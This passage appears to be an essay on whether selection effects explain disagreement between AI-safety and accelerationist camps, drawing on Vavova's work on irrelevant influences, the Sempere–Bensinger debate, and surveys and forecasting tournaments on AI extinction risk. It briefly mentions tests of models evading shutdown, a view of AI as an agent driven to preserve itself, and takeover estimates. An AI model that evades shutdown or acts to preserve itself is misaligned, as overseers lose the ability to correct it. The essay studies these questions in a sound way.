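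Roger White thinks such discoveries matter only because they point to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that intelligent people at Harvard considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. White imagines a Harvard with no graduate students and argues that any remaining worry is still about disagreement, now with the students it might have had. Vavova replies that a belief can be suspect even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. In her view, the worry is that the belief came from an unreliable process, and disagreement is one way of finding that out.

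Miriam Schoenfield approaches the problem through permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes justify more than one conclusion. One person may favour simple theories and another theories that explain more, and both may be reasonable. If so, learning that you would have believed something else at another university doesn't show that you are irrational. But Vavova reports that Schoenfield thinks Cohen may still have had reason to worry, because his training could have led him to violate his own standards of reasoning.

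Permissivism is appealing in the case of AI because it would allow both camps to be rational, even though some people put more weight on abstract arguments and others on how past technologies turned out. But it wouldn't make both camps right, and anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know which is closer to the truth.

Vavova's own answer starts from an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and come away convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that, for half of the participants, the video contained hidden cues that made them read the data in a particular way. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by remembering how convincing the data seemed, because it would have seemed convincing either way.

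How far your confidence should fall depends on how likely it is that the cues affected you and how much they reduce accuracy. For example, if people judge such data correctly 90% of the time without seeing the cues and 50% of the time after seeing them, a 50% chance that you saw them means your confidence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. With a 30% chance, it should be 78%.

Vavova generalises this into a rule that you should revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Adam Elga and David Christensen have defended similar principles about disagreement. The rule implies that Cohen should have been less confident in his belief, because he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. When graduates of the two schools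 hold opposite beliefs, at least one group must be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard group.

A safety researcher can apply the same test by asking how reliable the two camps are on matters other than AI risk. If the researcher thinks the camps are about equally good at reasoning, and chance decided which one they met first, they are in Cohen's position. They aren't if they have independent evidence that their own camp reasons better, which could include a good record of forecasting other events but not their belief that the other camp is wrong about AI.

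The test also shows that different filters have different consequences for members. Someone who found the arguments convincing because of anxiety, or who adopted the camp's beliefs to keep their friends, has reason to worry that something irrelevant influenced them. But direct selection on belief happens after a person has made up their mind, so it doesn't affect the belief of someone who judged the arguments carefully, accepted them and then joined. It makes the camp's unanimity uninformative to outsiders, but gives that member no reason for doubt.

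Real cases are often less clear than the pet therapy experiment, because nobody tells people what influenced them. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses such "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that learning about the influence can still give the person a reason to address the worry. A member of either camp might, for example, spend a few weeks reading the other side's best writers.

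### The philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion is the best-known example of a field whose experts hold a view that is unpopular among philosophers generally. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, about 72% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers surveyed.

A theist could argue that everyone else should defer to the specialists because they know the arguments best. An atheist could answer that believers are much more likely to specialise in the subject. If 15% of the pool of philosophers are theists and nobody changes their mind after specialising, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose the field to account for their share of the specialists. That is easy to imagine, since an atheist may see little reason to spend decades studying proofs of God's existence.

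Both explanations predict the same survey result. Tracking philosophers' views from before they specialised would help to distinguish the two. If those who started as atheists tended to become theists as they learned more, that would suggest the arguments had persuaded some of them, though the influence of believing colleagues could produce the same trend. The philosopher Helen De Cruz, who surveyed philosophers of religion about their work, concluded that factors such as upbringing influence their views and, tentatively, that this should worry them.

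Alignment researchers are in a similar position. They know the arguments for AI risk better than almost anyone, and they chose a field that makes most sense to people who accept those arguments. Unlike arguments about religion, arguments for AI risk include predictions about machines that people can build and study. Selection on belief can still explain why alignment researchers agree, but upbringing can't explain it as directly as it can for philosophers of religion. Most of those philosophers probably met religion as children, while few alignment researchers grew up with any view of AI risk.

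### How far the selection argument goes

A camp may be right about a danger even if 85% of its members believe in it and only 10% of the pool they came from does. An outsider who learns of this selection should return to roughly the view they would have held without knowing about the camp's agreement, and shouldn't treat the agreement as evidence against the danger. Large collections of ready-made rebuttals don't show that a camp is wrong either, since anti-creationists have built them and evolution is true.

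Self-selection can make a group more accurate than the pool its members come from. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 careful people who would judge the danger from AI correctly 80% of the time, and 9,000 others who would do so 50% of the time. About 53% of the pool would be right. If 10% of the careful people and 1% of the others join a camp, regardless of what they believe about AI, about 66% of its members would be right, so an outsider would do better to ask the camp than the pool.

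Members of both camps would probably like to think that their camp attracts people who reason well. The high need for cognition among effective altruists gives this some support, but need for cognition measures how much people enjoy thinking, which isn't the same as being good at it. Their record on questions with known answers would be better evidence. If a camp's members forecast elections or scientific results unusually well, their judgement on AI would deserve more weight, though perhaps only a little more if the danger is decades away and unlike anything they have predicted before.

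The people who declined to join are self-selected too. If 40% of all technically able people believed AI was dangerous, but non-believers were three times as likely to make a career of building it, only about 18% of AI developers would believe in the danger. Someone who treated the developers' views as unbiased would be making the same mistake as someone who trusted the safety camp's agreement, but in the opposite direction. Investors in AI companies are also self-selected, and they have money at stake as well. The fairest comparison is therefore with people who had no strong reason to enter either camp, though they may not know much about AI.

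An outsider could also check the arguments instead of counting how many people agree. In principle, selection then doesn't matter, because a valid argument from true premises is sound whoever wrote it, but the outsider can only check arguments that somebody has found and written down.

### The dispute over which arguments get found

The forecaster Nuño Sempere centred an influential critique on this point. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) objects to very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%, so he was disagreeing with the camp's most pessimistic members rather than dismissing the risk.

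He says that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put similar effort into finding arguments that it isn't. He quotes a discussion at Samotsvety, the forecasting group he belongs to, in which one member compares AI risk to Christian apologetics. Apologists may sincerely feel that they win every debate, because they have prepared answers to all the common objections and few atheists work full time on replies. Even a fair-minded visitor would think the apologists had the better case.

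The reason, on this account, is that sceptics leave. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is one in a million will usually go and do something else. Sceptics' objections may sound weak when a believer presses for details, partly because sceptics haven't spent years improving them. Sempere recommends an earlier essay on the same theme by the economist Phil Trammell.

This could mislead even a careful reader. Suppose there are 40 good arguments to be found on each side. If the believers have found 90% of theirs and the sceptics 20%, the reader will see 36 arguments for danger and 8 against. Weighing each one perfectly won't correct the imbalance, because nobody has found the sceptics' other 32 arguments.

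Sempere adds that believers tend to meet objections one at a time. Some say every newcomer has a personal reason for doubting AI risk, and they can usually talk the person out of it. Suppose there are ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of defeating the argument for AI risk. A newcomer who raises one will probably see it fail, and may then join. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The same arithmetic supports the believers if there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about which description fits better.

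He is also suspicious of the social setting. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he had helped at a rationality camp for teenagers that, in his view, made participants more pliable by isolating them from their normal lives. His complaint is about how people change after joining, and he admits that his experience may not generalise. Such changes would still add to the error that members of the AI safety camp share.

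The fullest reply in the comments came from someone whose job title at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was "Research Communications". This was almost certainly Rob Bensinger, since MIRI's staff profile *Rob Bensinger* describes the same kind of work and the commenter writes as a long-standing member of the institute. The commenter accepts that selection effects exist but considers them minor because, after decades of public debate with plenty of advocates on each side, anyone can find the main arguments with a little extra searching. The commenter also thinks effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do.

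Bensinger's best point is about diminishing returns. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, this matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. We can check this by supposing that an amount of effort E finds each argument with probability 1 − e^(−E), so that the search slows down as fewer arguments remain. With 40 arguments on each side and ten times as much effort on one of them:

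| | Effort (for danger / against) | Arguments found for danger | Arguments found against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the debate | 0.1 / 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Late in the debate | 30 / 3 | 40 | 38 |

The same tenfold imbalance matters a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the second, so the dispute depends largely on how thoroughly sceptics have searched for objections. Bensinger concedes that their effort, though perhaps greater in total, has been shallower, like the effort people make to win an argument at the office or write a popular article. This weakens the reply, because a million casual attempts may not find the best objections if those take years of specialised work to develop.

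Sempere answered that nobody works for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to be less worried. Another commenter thought one such list meant little compared with MIRI's many publications about the danger. Bensinger objected that publishing a lot doesn't discredit an organisation's view, because people who sincerely believe in a serious danger will naturally write about it a lot. This seems right, but the collection as a whole would still be lopsided even if every author were honest, and Sempere wasn't accusing anyone of hiding the counterarguments.

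Bensinger also argued that most of the pressure runs the other way. Machine learning researchers far outnumber people in AI safety and have financial and social reasons to say their work isn't dangerous. Academics have had reasons to avoid a subject that top journals rarely publish. Effective altruists in about 2010 risked sounding like cranks if they worried about AI, although by 2023 he thought they had an incentive to give medium-sized estimates, high enough to take seriously but lower than MIRI's. He didn't measure any of these pressures, and someone at MIRI may notice pressure against its view more easily than pressure in favour of it.

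MIRI's own history is more persuasive. By Bensinger's account, its founders originally wanted to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, and their social circle admired technology and distrusted regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky became worried only after examining the assumption that AI would turn out well. An early donor, the investor Peter Thiel, later stopped supporting the institute because it had become too gloomy. If this is accurate, the first members of the safety camp came from a group that favoured accelerationist views, and changed their minds anyway. That is much stronger evidence than agreement within a group selected for sharing a view. But it concerns a handful of people, and later recruits joined a community that already believed in the danger.

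The two also disagreed about what a reader should do. Bensinger thinks people should evaluate the arguments themselves. Similarly, in a later discussion about investigating the community's links to FTX (in *All of RobBensinger's Comments + Replies*), he wrote that he wouldn't assume something was a good idea just because most effective altruists agreed with it. This fits the selection argument well, since it gives no special weight to the number of people in the camp.

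Sempere replied that a reader can't ignore that someone has filtered the evidence. Experiments, mathematical proofs or very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but vague arguments would sway him much less. Bensinger warned that this attitude could become a trap. If the pessimists publish mostly reasons for worry, a sceptic may suspect them of leaving things out, and if they publish equally many reasons on each side, the sceptic may conclude that they aren't that worried.

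Another commenter, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found the arguments of the most worried experts persuasive, but lowered the resulting estimate to around 5% to allow for problems like the ones Sempere described. They noted that this approach gives experts an incentive to exaggerate if they know that others will discount what they say. A further commenter suspected that 5% was just a polite way of saying "can't rule it out", and asked why the answer wasn't one in a thousand. The selection argument doesn't settle that question, because it gives a reason to discount a camp's opinion but no way to tell by how much.

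Experiments on real AI systems reduce the problem but don't remove it. Whether a model evades its shutdown in a given test doesn't depend on what the researcher hoped to find, but researchers still choose which tests to run and which results to publish. People who expect danger will design more tests that could reveal it, while a company selling the model may prefer to measure how useful it is.

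## How the camps' views compare with those of less selected groups

If people join the AI safety camp because they already fear a catastrophe, groups less selected for that fear should be less afraid. AI researchers in general are less afraid. The typical AI safety leader gives about a 1 in 4 chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose power this century, while the typical AI researcher gives about a 1 in 20 chance that AI will cause such an outcome. The public is harder to compare because most Americans say they are worried but seem to mean something different from what the safety camp means.

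No comparable poll of accelerationists exists, so most of these comparisons concern the safety camp.

### AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of a small Centre for Effective Altruism summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people gave estimates of 70% or more. The question covered every cause, though most respondents were presumably thinking mainly of AI. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, so even people who work on the danger disagree a lot about how likely it is.

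They agreed more about timing. Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 2033, and the middle half of estimates fell between 2031 and 2036.

Several readers objected to how the attendees were chosen. One said the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook, given them memos by central figures in the field, and then polled them, and that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Another reader listed five schools of thought that the summit might have missed, including MIRI and the campaigners for a pause, and an attendee estimated that about half were decently represented. Since MIRI and the pause campaigners are especially pessimistic,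 the poll may have understated the camp's average fear as well as its disagreements.

Another objection was that people who expect advanced AI to be a century away have little reason to become AI safety leaders. Selection into the camp would therefore make the group's expected dates for advanced AI earlier, as well as raising its estimates of the risk.

### AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers was run in 2023 by AI Impacts, a research organisation that has received money from effective altruist funders. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 14% (2,778) took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. On one version of the question, which 1,321 people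 answered, the mean was 16.2%, so a worried minority pulled up the average here too.

Some researchers thought the survey's questions encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read them and declined to take part. He objected that for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without saying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the research, answered that AI researchers should be asked in at least one survey whether they see an existential risk. She also pointed out that she had written a well-known set of arguments against expecting one.

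If other sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the survey overstated concern. Half of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but if such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they made up only a third of those invited. Some people probably declined for reasons unrelated to their views, though. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, doesn't answer strangers' emails asking for more work.

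For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024. They avoided asking for probabilities and instead asked questions such as "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%).

The 3% figure leaves out related answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% named superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1% named human disempowerment. Some people may have given more than one of these answers, so the combined total is at most about 10%, which is still small but up to three times the narrower figure.

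The two surveys are also compatible. A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation by 2100 and still worry most about the fake videos circulating now. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for its framing, but asking for one worry also has a framing effect, because respondents can't report their other worries.

Their sample has a bigger problem with non-response. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis included only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English.

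About half of the researchers (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI may therefore make people more open to joining either camp without determining which one they join.

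The more recent *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys AI experts, accurate forecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, approaches experts in several fields, including economics, which should reduce how much interest in the topic affects who takes part. In May and June 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

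The panel also expects AGI later than the summit attendees do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all. The attendees' median was 2033. The attendees' definition of AGI covered physical jobs and the panel's didn't, which should have made the attendees' date later.

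### The public

The public is more negative about AI than the researchers who build it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

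Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as wanting to slow development but not stop it. The safety camp's view on the speed of AI is therefore close to the majority's, and accelerationists are unusual in theirs.

Even where the public agrees with the safety camp about speed, its reasons may differ. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but respondents were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others.

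Expressing concern also differs from making a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public said 35%, while the median expert said 62%. If most people expected AI to threaten everyone's survival, they should have rated this much smaller disaster as more likely than the experts did.

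The public's estimates of the chance of extinction depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In one case, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed. We therefore can't use these estimates to judge whether the safety camp's are too high.

Public concern also follows politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Temperament can't explain such a quick change, or the swings in Jones's survey.

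Polls of the public avoid self-selection into a camp, but most respondents have never examined the arguments. Their answers therefore show what people think before encountering either camp's arguments.

### Learning or selection?

Safety leaders could be more worried than other researchers because studying the arguments worried them, or because worried people chose to study the arguments. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, fits both explanations.

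Field found that the experts' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety research and wanted AGI sooner, while the second knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

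On average, safety researchers disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry leaned towards agreeing. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

Ten safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could account for the reported link between familiarity and concern. Most came through the fellowship programme where Field did the research. As a group, they scored about 1.4 standard deviations below the other experts on the "overstated" question. If they were also 1.8 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, they would produce a correlation of about −0.22 between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated, even if the two were unrelated among the other hundred experts. That is close to the −0.23 Field reports.

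Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different passages had similar effects. This counts against the idea that experts would join the safety camp if they heard the arguments. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and 24 of the 111 experts dropped out before the final part.

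The Harvard event in March 2026 gave people longer to think. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. Soares and Kestin polled the audience before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 people for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

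The median estimate of the risk, assuming that nobody restrains AI companies, was already 50% beforehand. It rose to 70%. That looks much larger than the rise in the mean, partly because people chose from wide bands, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
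|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers seem to have learned something, or at least been persuaded, while people who knew the subject had heard most of it before. Ten experts are too few to support a stronger conclusion. Even if each had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people just below them in the table, there would be about an 8% chance that none would.

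The event drew people who were already concerned about AI risk. Before it began, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 in other polls that used the same statement. Attendees' familiarity with AI risk was also unrelated to their estimates of it before the event, unlike in Field's sample. That could easily happen if people who knew little about AI risk came only when they were already worried.

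The event therefore shows how the two processes can reinforce each other. Worried people are more likely to turn up, and those new to the arguments leave more worried. It can't show how the talk would affect people who would never choose to attend. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

### A tournament and a debate

Another comparison is with people chosen for their accuracy instead of their interest in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years, and 89 were experts, many of them in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another.

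*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were, as one might expect from those who mostly talk to people who agree with them.

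Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. This may be right, but the pattern could also arise without such bias. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 2060 should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

The tournament's participants were also selected to some degree. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters may be a filtered group too, since those who became very worried about AI might have left forecasting to work on it. Good forecasters also disagree with one another. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

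The institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the debate can show why two informed groups disagree, but not how common each view is.

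The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI risk. Participants read background material, held video calls and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

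Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, with both groups giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. One of the best cruxes they could find that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

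The two groups differed more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and included less severe disasters, such as a major fall in population. The worried group put the probability at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

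Definitions account for a little of the gap. The debate's definition covered only extinction or a collapse that left humanity tiny or desperately poor for a million years, so it excluded a world in which billions of people lived on under the permanent control of machines. One reader who expects an AI takeover thought only about a quarter of takeovers would meet the definition. Multiplying the sceptics' estimate by four to adjust for this would still leave it below 0.5%.

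The organisers also noticed that the sceptics answered emails more readily and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggested that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to experience. The worried participants trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, as the account of systemizing would predict. But nobody gave the 22 participants a personality test, and people with demanding jobs may miss deadlines whatever their temperament.

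One reader of the results suggested an explanation for the long arguments that doesn't depend on a difference in temperament. Sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who expects one has to explain, step by step, why the future will break with the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

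### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters most of all. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
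| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four tests aren't independent, because general progress in language models drove all four results. If we treat them as a single test, with the average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, the results favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, which would give about 65 to 1. The experts evidently had a better sense of how fast AI would improve, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

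Forecasts about climate technology suggest one reason for caution about the AI experts' better record. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen. Climate and AI have different experts, but if specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, the AI experts may have done better partly because their field did advance rapidly.

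Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about existential risk. An outsider therefore can't settle the dispute by siding with the better forecasters. But the participants' scores were fairly close together, which would make any real correlation harder to see.

Accurate forecasts of AI progress also do little to settle the risk of catastrophe, because both sides already agreed that powerful AI was likely. The worried group put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 88% and the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Assuming that a catastrophe requires powerful AI, their estimates imply a 20% / 88%, or about 23%, chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The sceptics' figures were 90% and 0.12%, which imply a chance of about 0.13%. A sceptic who became certain that powerful AI was coming would therefore raise their overall estimate of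 catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

The speed of progress could matter more than this. The experts on the 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely by 2100 with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the sceptics made the same adjustment, their 0.12% would become 0.6%, still about a thirtieth of the worried group's estimate. A sceptic who came to expect AI to overtake humanity this century instead of around 2450 might have to raise their estimate much further.

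Superforecasters have come to expect faster AI progress since the tournament. By spring 2026, those on the panel gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, slightly earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. So faster progress has brought the two groups' forecasts of AI capabilities together, and capabilities were the easiest part of the disagreement to test.

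The harder part depends on whether AI systems develop dangerous goals and how well governments and companies respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the AI forecasters with the best records earned them mostly on technical questions. The paper's example is *What 2026 Looks Like* by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. His technical predictions mostly held up, but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

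AI forecasters might eventually give a less partisan opinion, since they have no career in either camp. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on unusual ones. The AI forecasters also learned from text that members of both camps helped to write, so they could repeat the camps' errors.

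More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will again look better at predicting AI progress, but the result won't show whether AGI is likely to cause a catastrophe.
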